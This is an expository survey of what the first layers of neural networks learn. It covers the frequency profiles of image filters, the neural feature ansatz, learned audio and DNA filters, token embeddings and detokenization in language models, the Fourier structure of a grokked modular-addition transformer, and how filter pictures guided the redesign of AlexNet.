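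Freezing the first layer can make a fully connected network much less accurate on new data. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers to detect glasses in 96-by-96-pixel photographs of faces. Networks with frozen and trainable first layers fitted the training data equally well, but those with frozen first layers made considerably more errors on new faces. In the trainable version, the first layer's weights became concentrated on the pixels around the eyes. A random first layer mixes those few useful pixels with the rest of the face, so later layers have to learn to separate them again using limited data.

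### Learning from chance correlations

Chowers and Weiss explained why gradient descent would produce the hump from random labels, but for a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU. It sums each filter's responses over all positions, then averages those sums to get its output. It learns by gradient descent on the squared error. They assumed that the patches within an image are uncorrelated with each other, and that the labels are uncorrelated with each principal component.

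Because the network is linear, the principal components can be treated one at a time. Let *a* be the dot product of the average filter with one component, starting from zero. Leaving out constant factors, each step of training changes it by

a ← a + η(b − λ²a)

where η is the learning rate. λ is the typical size (the root mean square) of the dot product between a training patch and this component, so it is large for patterns that are strong in photographs. b measures how well the component happens to predict the labels in the training set. Repeating the step t times gives

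a = b · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ²

If the labels have nothing to do with the component, b would be zero with infinite data. In a finite training set, it is not quite zero. Among 50,000 randomly labelled images, the ones called "truck" will by luck be slightly brighter or more stripy than the rest. The size of this accident is typically proportional to λ, because a strong component adds larger numbers to the average. Replacing b by λ gives the formula for the energy profile:

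e ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ

The remaining terms depend only on the images (λ) and the training procedure (η and t), not on the labels. So in this simple network, true and random labels lead to the same profile, and so do different sets of small starting weights.

Chowers and Weiss overstate how exact this is. They argue that as the dataset grows, the size of b converges to its expected value. But the expected value shrinks at the same rate as the random variation around it, so the variation stays at about 76% of the expected value however much data there is. For one output and one training run, b is proportional to λ only on average. Averaging over many classes or runs would reduce the variation.

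### Three components and the drift towards whitening

Take a learning rate of 0.1 and three components: a strong, coarse one with λ = 3, a medium one with λ = 1 and a weak, fine one with λ = 0.1. The formula gives these energies:

| Training steps | Coarse, λ = 3 | Medium, λ = 1 | Fine, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 6.3 |
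| No limit | 0.33 | 1.00 | 10 |

After one step, the energy is ηλ, so the filters favour the strongest components of the images. The coarse component then stops growing almost at once, because its corrections are large and its final value is small, as a strong input needs only a small weight. The fine component can grow thirty times as large, but this takes thousands of steps. After 20 steps, the medium component has the most energy, which is the hump that Chowers and Weiss saw in real networks.

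With longer training, the hump moves towards finer patterns. Its peak is at roughly λ = 1.12/√(ηt), which is 0.79 after 20 steps. Training four times as long halves the peak's λ.

Multiplying each energy by its λ gives the typical strength of that component after the filters have acted. In the limit, the three products are 0.33 × 3, 1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1. These all equal 1, so every component comes through equally strongly, which is whitening. After 20 steps, the products are 1.0, 0.88 and 0.02, so the filters have whitened the strong components but barely begun to whiten the weak one.

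This is close to a theory of early vision that Atick and Redlich proposed in 1990, and Chowers and Weiss compare the two. In the theory, the visual system whitens only the components that are much stronger than the noise, because amplifying weak ones would mostly amplify noise. In the linear network, the weak components stay weak only because training stops before they grow.

### How well the formula fits real networks

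Real networks have many layers and nonlinear functions, and they train on a different loss. Chowers and Weiss therefore compared their formula with the profiles of actual networks. They kept the learning rate in the formula fixed and chose the number of steps that gave the best match. The correlations were 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on average for five models trained on ImageNet, compared with about 0.1 for random starting weights. For networks that learned to tell two classes apart, such as dogs from cats or boats from planes, the correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

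Adjusting one number gets the overall shape about right, but two hump-shaped curves can fairly easily have a correlation of 0.9. The other checks are stronger evidence. One tested whether the formula's assumption about labels holds in ordinary datasets. In CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the correlation between each class and the strength of each component was close to zero, because a 3 × 3 patch of fur or sky contains very little information about what is in the photograph.

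Another check measured whitening directly. In the original images, pixels 10 apart still have a correlation above 0.5. Random filters leave this almost unchanged, while trained filters reduce it to about 0.2. Perfect whitening would reduce it to zero, so trained first layers partly whiten their input, even though whitening isn't part of the training objective.

Chowers and Weiss also changed the data to see whether the profiles would change too. In one experiment they multiplied a single principal component of every patch by a constant, which changes the images' statistics without tying them to the labels. With the new value of λ, the formula still matched the networks' profiles.

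In the other experiment, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 images by ranking them according to how much of one component they contained, then dividing them into ten equal classes. This made the labels depend directly on the statistics of small patches. When they used the 15th of the 27 components, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero. Different tasks usually lead to similar first layers because the labels people care about have so little to do with individual patches, but a task that depends on those patches can change the first layer a great deal.

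That last result goes beyond the linear model. The new labels depend on a pattern's strength, not its sign, so a patch and its photographic negative count equally. For most components, a linear network could hardly detect this relationship, because the positive and negative cases would cancel. A network with ReLU can detect it by adding the outputs of a filter and its negative.

### The formula leaves the shapes of filters unexplained

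An energy profile describes the frequencies in a whole layer, and very different filters can share the same one. Suppose filter A has vertical stripes and filter B has horizontal stripes. Replace them with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. For any component, if the old dot products were a and b, the new squares add up to

(a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2 = a² + b²

so the energy profile is exactly the same. But the new filters are plaids. The profile cannot distinguish a layer of clean Gabor filters from a layer of plaids or from suitably blurred noise.

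An even more basic limitation of the linear network is that every filter receives the same update at every step. The filters all learn the same pattern and differ only in their random starting weights, so the network would not develop stripes at many orientations, as AlexNet does.

Whitening alone would not produce those stripes either, since it depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field argued that capturing many important forms of structure in natural images requires statistics involving more than two pixels at a time, so they turned to sparse coding. Bell and Sejnowski turned to independence for the same reason. Chowers and Weiss explain fairly well why trained first layers favour certain frequencies. The work on natural scenes offers a better clue to why localised stripes appear, but it does not show how an ordinary classifier would learn them.

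### Why random labels still teach a network something

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google had already found part of this pattern. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) proves that first-layer weights have, on average, the same principal components as the data if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the labels are random and the starting weights have no preferred direction. The principal components of the weights come from their covariance, a table of how each pair of weights varies together across filters.

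The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of one principal component in Gaussian data leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. It doesn't affect random labels, because they don't depend on the data. Training is therefore equally likely to produce a filter or the same filter with that component reversed, so across many filters the component is uncorrelated with any other. This holds for any number of labels, any learning rate and a wide range of architectures, including nonlinear ones.

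Symmetry determines the directions but not how much weight each one gets. Maennel and colleagues measured this and found that the weight typically rises and then falls as the component gets stronger in the data, with both random and real labels. They suggested informally that the network learns strong components faster, but that very strong ones would dominate the rest, so training limits their weight. Two years later, Chowers and Weiss's formula gave a curve of the same general shape.

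The shared directions are hard to see in individual filters. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks, each with 64 first-layer filters of 5 × 5 pixels, on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The match with the data became visible when they computed the principal components of all the filters together.

Maennel and colleagues' most useful experiment separated the effect of a layer's overall statistics from that of its particular filters. A network first trained on random labels often learns a new set of labels faster than one starting from scratch, even when its weights are rescaled to their original size. The researchers replaced the trained first-layer filters with random ones drawn with the same covariance. In a small network on CIFAR-10, this gave the same speed-up to within measurement error, so the exact shapes of the filters made no measurable difference.

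They could also skip the first round of training and calculate suitable starting weights from the images. For a network with three convolutional layers, test accuracy after 100 training steps was 31% with ordinary random weights, 33% with calculated weights in the first layer and 40% with calculated weights in all three. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 53%, 55% and 56%. This makes the frozen-layer result less puzzling, because the right mix of frequencies can help a network learn faster even if a deep network eventually does as well without it.

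### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different sort of regularity, which relates the first layer to what the whole network has learned. They call it the neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) Put the filters or neurons of the first layer in the rows of a table W. The ansatz is that, after training,

WᵀW ∝ (average of ∇f ∇fᵀ)^α

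The left side, WᵀW, summarises the weights. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input, and each other entry is the sum, over all units, of the product of a unit's weights on two different inputs. The energy profile can be computed from this matrix, because eᵢ² = uᵢᵀWᵀWuᵢ/K.

On the right, ∇f is the gradient of the network's output f, a list of how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. Multiplying every pair of entries and averaging over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product. For the simple function f = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is always (3, 1) and the table is

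| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 |

The exponent α is a positive number, often 1/2 or 1. Roughly, the ansatz means the first layer gives most weight to the inputs that most affect the answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 to 0.998 between the two sides for four fully connected networks trained to detect a five o'clock shadow, a necktie, a smile or rosy cheeks in CelebA photographs. Another network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, and the diagonal of WᵀW showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Giving everyone in the test photographs the same lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27 points, to slightly above chance.

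Here the task clearly shapes the first layer. This need not conflict with the results of Chowers and Weiss. A fully connected neuron has a separate weight for every position in the picture, and some positions, like the eyes, carry a lot of information about the label. A convolutional filter uses the same few weights everywhere, so it cannot weight some positions more than others. It can only respond more strongly to some small patterns than to others, and in ordinary photographs those patterns have little to do with the label.

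### Do edge detectors come from the task or the images?

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended the ansatz to convolutional layers by taking gradients with respect to small patches. In AlexNet and VGG13, the correlation between the two sides was above 0.9 in every layer. They then tried to produce edge detectors without a neural network. They used a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new image with the training images, and trained it in rounds:

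1. Fit the kernel machine to labelled images.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product of its predictions over patches.
3. Use this table to re-weight the patches, and repeat.

The leading patterns in the table for photographs of house numbers looked like edge detectors. They also picked out the edges in ImageNet photographs of completely different objects. Beaglehole and colleagues concluded that edge detectors come from the nature of the task, not from specific properties of the architecture.

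The experiment is good evidence that the patterns don't depend on a network's architecture, since a kernel machine has no layers of neurons. It is weaker evidence that they depend on the task, because every dataset combined a task with photographs. The photographs alone might be responsible, and the random-label experiments suggest that they largely are. The principal components of small patches also include gradients from dark to light, which look a lot like edge detectors. Given Maennel and colleagues' result, we would therefore expect edge-like patterns in such a table even if the labels were random.

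The ansatz is also limited because it relates a trained network's weights to that same network's sensitivities. If the network is sensitive to edges, the ansatz predicts edge filters, but it doesn't explain why the network became sensitive to edges.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the relation for linear networks with any number of layers L, with exponent α = 1/L. The simplest case has one weight per layer, all equal to w. The output is then wᴸ times the input, so the squared gradient is w²ᴸ, and raising this to the power 1/L gives w², the square of the first weight. With three layers and w = 2, the gradient is 8, its square is 64 and the cube root of that is 4. The general proof requires the layers to start out balanced in a particular sense, but weight decay balances them as training continues.

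The relation can fail in networks that use ReLU. Tansley and colleagues consider f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two hidden neurons can compute this exactly, using one neuron for each input. Neither neuron has weights on both inputs, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are zero. But both inputs affect the output whenever both are positive, which is a quarter of the time, so the off-diagonal entries of the average gradient outer product are 1/4. No choice of α makes them zero, so the ansatz is false even though the network fits its target perfectly.

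Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with an equation they could derive. When training with weight decay has fully converged, two forces on the weights cancel: the decay pulls them towards zero, and the data pulls them towards a lower loss. Writing this balance down and multiplying by Wᵀ gives, for the first layer,

WᵀW = −(1/nβ) · (g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ)

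Here β is the strength of the weight decay, xᵢ is the i-th of n training inputs, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The equation depends on both the images (through xᵢ) and the task (through gᵢ, which depends on the labels). In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases where the ansatz's prediction was almost unrelated to the true weights, while their equation still held. However, the equation applies only at convergence and only with weight decay, and many practical networks are not trained to convergence.

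In a 2026 survey, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact", though often strikingly accurate, and say it has only partial theoretical explanations. They also note that Barlow's idea of efficient coding seems to extend well from the visual cortex to the edge filters of convolutional networks, and they expect the dynamics of learning to explain why.

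## What do first layers learn from text, sound, DNA and image patches?

Anyone can draw AlexNet's first-layer filters because each one has the same shape as a patch of a photograph. In other networks, a first-layer filter has the shape of a snippet of sound or a stretch of DNA. People can read such a filter if they already have a good way to view that kind of input, as they do for sound and DNA. A language model receives token numbers, which have no natural visual form, so researchers have to read its first layers indirectly.

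### Image patches

A vision transformer is a transformer applied to images. The models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut each image into square patches and treat the patches as tokens. In one model the patches are 32 pixels on a side, so each holds 3,072 numbers. The first layer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the numbers in the patch. The weights for each sum form a filter, so the layer has 1,024 filters, each of which can be shown as a 32-by-32 colour picture.

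Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew the main principal components of the whole set of filters instead of single filters. In AlexNet, ReLU acts on each filter's output separately, so it matters which filter has which stripes. A patch embedding has no nonlinear function, and its outputs go straight into the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged. Later layers could therefore exactly undo a change like the earlier swap of stripes for plaids. This is a good reason to draw the principal components, because they barely change under such a rotation, while single filters may be arbitrary mixtures.

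The components show stripes, checks and soft areas of colour. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say they resemble plausible building blocks for the fine structure within an image patch. But the principal components of photographs look similar, and Maennel and colleagues' work on random labels suggests that filters tend to inherit them. So these patterns probably come from the photographs at least as much as from the task.

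Vision transformers may also differ from each other more than convolutional networks do. Nordström (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, drew the same kind of picture for newer models and noted that the filters of DINOv2, which learns without labels, look qualitatively different from those of DeiT III, which learns with them. This comparison was made by eye, without computing anything like an energy profile.

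The model also adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. The raw numbers in these vectors mean little to a reader, but a researcher can pick one position and colour every other square of the grid by how similar its vector is to the vector at that position. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' pictures, patches that are close together or in the same row or column have similar vectors, which shows that the model learned the layout of the image from scratch.

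### Sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second, and a first-layer filter for raw audio is a short list of weights. Drawn as a line, it is a wiggle whose pitch is hard to judge by eye. Researchers therefore plot its frequency response, as in *Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals* (2019), which describes a speech recogniser:

1. Add zeros to the end of the filter. A filter with 50 weights gives a response only every 320 Hz at 16,000 readings per second, and the zeros fill in a smooth curve between those points without adding information.
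2. Take the Fourier transform and keep its size at each frequency.
3. Find the centre frequency, where the response is strongest.
4. Sort the filters by centre frequency and draw each one as a column, bright where it responds strongly.

The picture usually looks random before the filters are sorted, because training doesn't put them in any particular order. After sorting, the bright spots form a rising curve. Most of the filters are band-pass, like the striped ones in AlexNet, and together they cover most of the frequency range.

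The shape of the curve varies. In *End-to-End Environmental Sound Classification using a 1D Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), the centre frequencies are spaced roughly logarithmically, with more filters for low sounds. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) reports filters similar to the Gammatone bank, a standard model of the filtering in the human ear. But the multi-span speech recogniser learned a spacing rather different from the mel scale, which engineers designed to match human hearing, so these results don't show that networks in general learn to filter sound as the ear does.

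*Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* also describes a network that is an exception to the random ordering. The layer after the first slides a 3 × 3 grid over both time and filter number, so it can combine only filters with neighbouring numbers. Filters with similar frequencies ended up next to each other before any sorting.

These plots leave out phase. *Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) found that many filters were time-shifted copies of one another. Such copies have almost identical frequency responses, so only a plot of the weights shows the shift.

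Some designers build the band-pass shape in. In *A Multi-Head Relevance Weighting Framework For Learning Raw Waveform Audio Representations* (2021), every filter has the form

g(n) = cos(2πμn) · exp(−n²μ²/2)

where n counts readings from the centre and μ is the centre frequency in cycles per reading, the only number that differs between filters. This is a one-dimensional Gabor function with σ = 1/μ. A filter for 1,000 Hz has σ = 16 readings and a response about 160 Hz wide, while one for 4,000 Hz has σ = 4 and a response about 640 Hz wide. High-pitched filters are thus precise about time and vague about pitch.

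Like VGG-16's 3 × 3 filters, very short audio filters are too small to show a recognisable pattern. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) used filters only three readings long, so it searched for the input sound that activated each filter most and plotted that sound's spectrum.

### DNA

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A network receives it as four rows, one per letter, with a 1 wherever that letter occurs and a 0 elsewhere. A filter 19 letters long has 4 × 19 = 76 weights, each setting how much one letter at one position adds to the filter's output. Biologists use tables of the same shape to describe motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins bind to DNA, so they can compare a filter with a database of known motifs.

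Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, drew their filters from activations instead of raw weights. They ran each filter over the test sequences, kept those where it reached at least 70% of its highest possible activation, and lined up the stretches that produced the peaks. They then drew a logo in which the letters at each place have a total height of

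2 + Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each letter. If the letter is always the same, the height is 2. It falls to 1 for two equally common letters and to 0 if all four are equally common.

To find out when a filter learns a whole motif, they planted motifs for 12 proteins in random DNA and trained networks to detect which motifs each sequence contained. Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters long, followed by max-pooling, which divides each filter's activations into windows and passes on only the largest from each. The table shows the results for increasing window sizes, on the planted sequences and on real DNA. AUROC is the chance that a network ranks a sequence with the motif (or, in real DNA, the binding site) above one without it.

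| Window (letters) | Filters matching a planted motif | AUROC, planted | Filters matching a relevant motif, real DNA | AUROC, real DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.972 | 2% | 0.918 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.955 | 51% | 0.907 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.964 | 75% | 0.903 |
| 25 | 98% | 0.973 | 75% | 0.903 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.958 | 74% | 0.889 |

The networks were about equally accurate, but their first layers looked very different. Koo and Eddy explain this with two filters that detect the fragments CAC and GTG. With a window of three letters, the second layer can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC because it receives the rough position of each fragment. With a window of 20, it can often detect only that both fragments are nearby, not which came first. Fragments are then not enough to distinguish the two sequences, so training continues until the first layer has learned whole motifs.

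Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, pooling windows of 50 letters overlapped so heavily that the second layer received as many numbers as with windows of two, yet 89% of first-layer filters still learned whole motifs. In the second, the windows were small, but each second-layer filter could look at only one position and so could not join fragments. In that test, 75% of first-layer filters matched planted motifs. The network with no pooling assembled whole motifs in its second layer, where 85% of the filters matched.

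A first-layer filter with no recognisable pattern may therefore still be a useful part of a larger one. A match to a known motif can also be misleading. With windows of four letters, 45% of the filters matched some motif in the database, but only 13% matched one that Koo and Eddy had planted. A biologist who didn't know which motifs were planted would have taken many of the other matches for discoveries.

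### Token embeddings

A language model's first layer is a table with one row per token. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens, and its smallest version gives each one a vector of 768 numbers, for a total of 38.6 million weights. The input is a row number, and the layer looks up that row. Token 5,000 is no more like token 5,001 than like any other token. The columns have no natural order either, and because the vectors go into the residual stream, rotating them all would make no difference. A picture of the table would therefore look like random noise, even if the table had a lot of structure.

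Researchers compare rows instead. They list a token's nearest neighbours, which are the tokens whose vectors make the smallest angle with its own. These are often other forms of the same word or words with related meanings. Researchers also project the vectors onto two or three principal components and plot them as a map. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings in large models lie mostly in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. That is still far more than two dimensions, so tokens that are close on a map may be far apart in the model.

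Another method is to follow the embedding straight to the output. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers at all, which multiplies the embedding table W_E by the unembedding table W_U, the final weights that score every possible next token:

scores = W_U W_E

This model gets only the current token as input, so it can learn at most how often each token follows each other one. Suppose "Barack" is followed by "Obama" 90% of the time and by "Hussein" 1% of the time. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to an additive constant, so the scores for "Obama" and "Hussein" should ideally differ by ln 90, or about 4.5. In the product, unlike in the embedding table, both the rows and the columns correspond to tokens, so anyone who knows the language can read it.

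Real transformers contain this direct path too, but it no longer matches plain word-pair statistics, because the other layers also predict some of them. Elhage and colleagues say it often handles pairs that general grammar doesn't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table for embedding and unembedding. That makes the product of the two nearly symmetric, so on its own it would favour "Barack" after "Obama" almost as much as the reverse.

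### The first attention and MLP layers

Many words reach a model in pieces, such as "Liber" and "tarian", and early layers have to join them. Researchers have studied this job, called detokenization, more than most others.

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head gives every earlier token a score and takes more information from those with higher scores. In the first attention layer the scores depend only on token embeddings e and position vectors p. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to split the score in GPT-2 into six terms. The two most useful are

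eᵢ W eⱼᵀ (how well the tokens go together) and pᵢ W pⱼᵀ (how the positions relate)

where W combines the head's weights, i is the current position and j an earlier one. Leaving out a scaling factor, the first term is again a table with tokens on both sides. In two heads, the token that scores highest for "iens" is "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", one of these heads ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" at the top. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found all this without running the model on any text.

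MLP neurons are harder to read from weights, so the main studies recorded activations. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of models from Meta. In the first half of the largest, 66-billion-parameter model, they found 5,351 neurons that respond to just one to five tokens, usually forms of one word. For example, one neuron responds to "weather" and "Weather" by raising the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowering that of "weather" itself. Over 80% of these neurons lower the score of the token that activates them. In some layers, more than 70% of all neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of text, though some of these may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared.

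Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that detect phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found many that seemed almost perfect, until they checked them on more text and found that the neurons also responded to lots of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed. (Storing phrases in overlapping sets of neurons is an example of superposition, which a later section covers.)

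In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested what each part contributes. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and split them into smaller tokens. After "po" + "or", the model's internal vector near the output closely matches the one for the whole word "poor". After "err" + "or", the match with "error" is much worse. They then copied the output of the model's second attention layer from the successful run into the failed one. Averaged over thousands of such pairs, this moved the vector 53% of the way to the successful word.

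They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of the MLP layer that follows closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Failures to combine the pieces can affect what the model writes. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

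Both steps occurred in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention heads use the distance between tokens directly, needed one to five layers, while those with a learned vector for each position, like GPT-2, needed five to ten. In the largest GPT-2, copying the whole residual stream after the second layer closed only 2% of the gap. Kamoda and colleagues' tables therefore show which pieces GPT-2's first layer attends to, but the model mostly joins them in later layers.

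The newest of the twelve models, Gemma 2, dates from 2024. The experiment covers only words that also exist as single tokens, because the comparison requires the whole-word token. Rare names and technical terms, which models always have to assemble from several tokens, may work differently.

### A decoded embedding: the modular-addition network

The clearest example of a readable embedding is in the small transformer mentioned earlier, which learned clock-face addition. It has one attention layer, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and an embedding of 128 numbers for each of the 113 inputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

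Here the tokens do have a natural order, so Nanda and colleagues could take a Fourier transform of the embedding table along the numbers 0 to 112. If the table were random, all 56 possible frequencies would be about equally strong. Only six stood out, and later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency k, the embedding of a number a contains

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

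These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. At k = 1, adding 1 to the number turns the point by 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7. Their angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is equivalent to 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. This matches the arithmetic, because 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113.

The network has the coordinates of the two points, not their angles, but it can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

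cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers do this approximately. The output weights then score every possible answer c using a similar identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one frequency would not be enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. Adding frequencies solves this, because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, off by 16, would score about 2.6.

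Nanda and colleagues tested this account. For frequency 14, they found that the output weights extracted 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb) from the MLP neurons, very close to the equal coefficients in the identity. Cosines of w(a + b − c) at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the final scores. Removing any one of these frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. The last result is the most convincing, because it shows that the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harmful.

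But the embedding doesn't determine what the rest of the network does with it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two methods that start from the same circles, which Zhong and colleagues named the clock and the pizza. The clock multiplies coordinates, as above. The pizza simply adds the two points:

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

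The direction of the result depends on a + b, so later layers can still get the answer from it. But the result's length depends on a − b, and is almost zero when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle.

The clock and pizza methods are easy to confuse. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock formula explains 81% of the variance even in artificial scores built to follow the pizza method. A better test holds a − b fixed and measures how much of the variation in the right answer's score remains. Zhong and colleagues got 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, and the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* were all above 0.97.

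The number of frequencies varies too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which one-layer transformers used only a few frequencies, while networks with a single MLP layer used all the available ones. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not converge to a single frequency.

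In multiplication, whether a pattern is visible can depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, cites earlier researchers who trained transformers to multiply with the same clock-face arithmetic, took the Fourier transform and found every frequency present, with no clear pattern. Nguyen links the learned method to discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For instance, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5, and so does 12. A network could therefore multiply by using the clock method to add the exponents. Its embedding would show a few clean waves if the numbers were listed as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, but would look disordered if they were listed as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

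## What is a picture of the first layer good for?

Researchers have mainly used pictures of an image network's first layer to find faults in the network's design or training. The pictures also suggested that researchers could save work by copying the first layer from an existing network or designing its filters by hand.

### The redesign of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, rebuilt AlexNet and came within 0.1 percentage points of its published error. They drew the first layer's filters and used a projection method to picture the second layer. The first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns, but few for anything in between. The pictures of the second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's large stride, the distance each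 filter moves at a time, which is four pixels in AlexNet.

Suppose a photograph contains stripes that repeat every five pixels. With a stride of four, each step moves the filter four-fifths of a cycle forwards, which gives the same activation as moving it one-fifth of a cycle backwards. The activations therefore repeat every five steps, or 20 pixels, as if the stripes were four times as wide. With a stride of two, each step covers only two-fifths of a cycle, and the activations keep the true spacing. In general, activations computed every *s* pixels can represent patterns of up to 1/(2*s*) cycles per pixel.

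Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from four to two. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones. The table gives the errors on ImageNet's validation photographs. For top-5 error, a photograph counts as wrong only if the right class is not among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
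| AlexNet, rebuilt | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

The pictures led to a better network, but the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Zeiler and Fergus also increased the stride in the second layer and restored connections that AlexNet had left out to fit on two GPUs. The new first layer has 60% fewer weights but applies them at four times as many positions, so it needs about 60% more multiplications. Widening three of the later layers then cut the top-5 error to 16.0%, an improvement that nobody could have predicted from a picture of the first layer.

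Drawing the filters during training also revealed that a few of them dominated the rest. Zeiler and Fergus fixed this by scaling a filter back whenever the typical size (root mean square) of its weights exceeded 0.1, so that it equalled 0.1 again. This kind of fault is visible only if all the filters share one colour range.

### Are messy filters a sign of a fault?

Networks trained on ordinary photographs so often learn stripes and blobs in their first layer that anything else makes people suspect a software bug or badly chosen training settings, according to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014).

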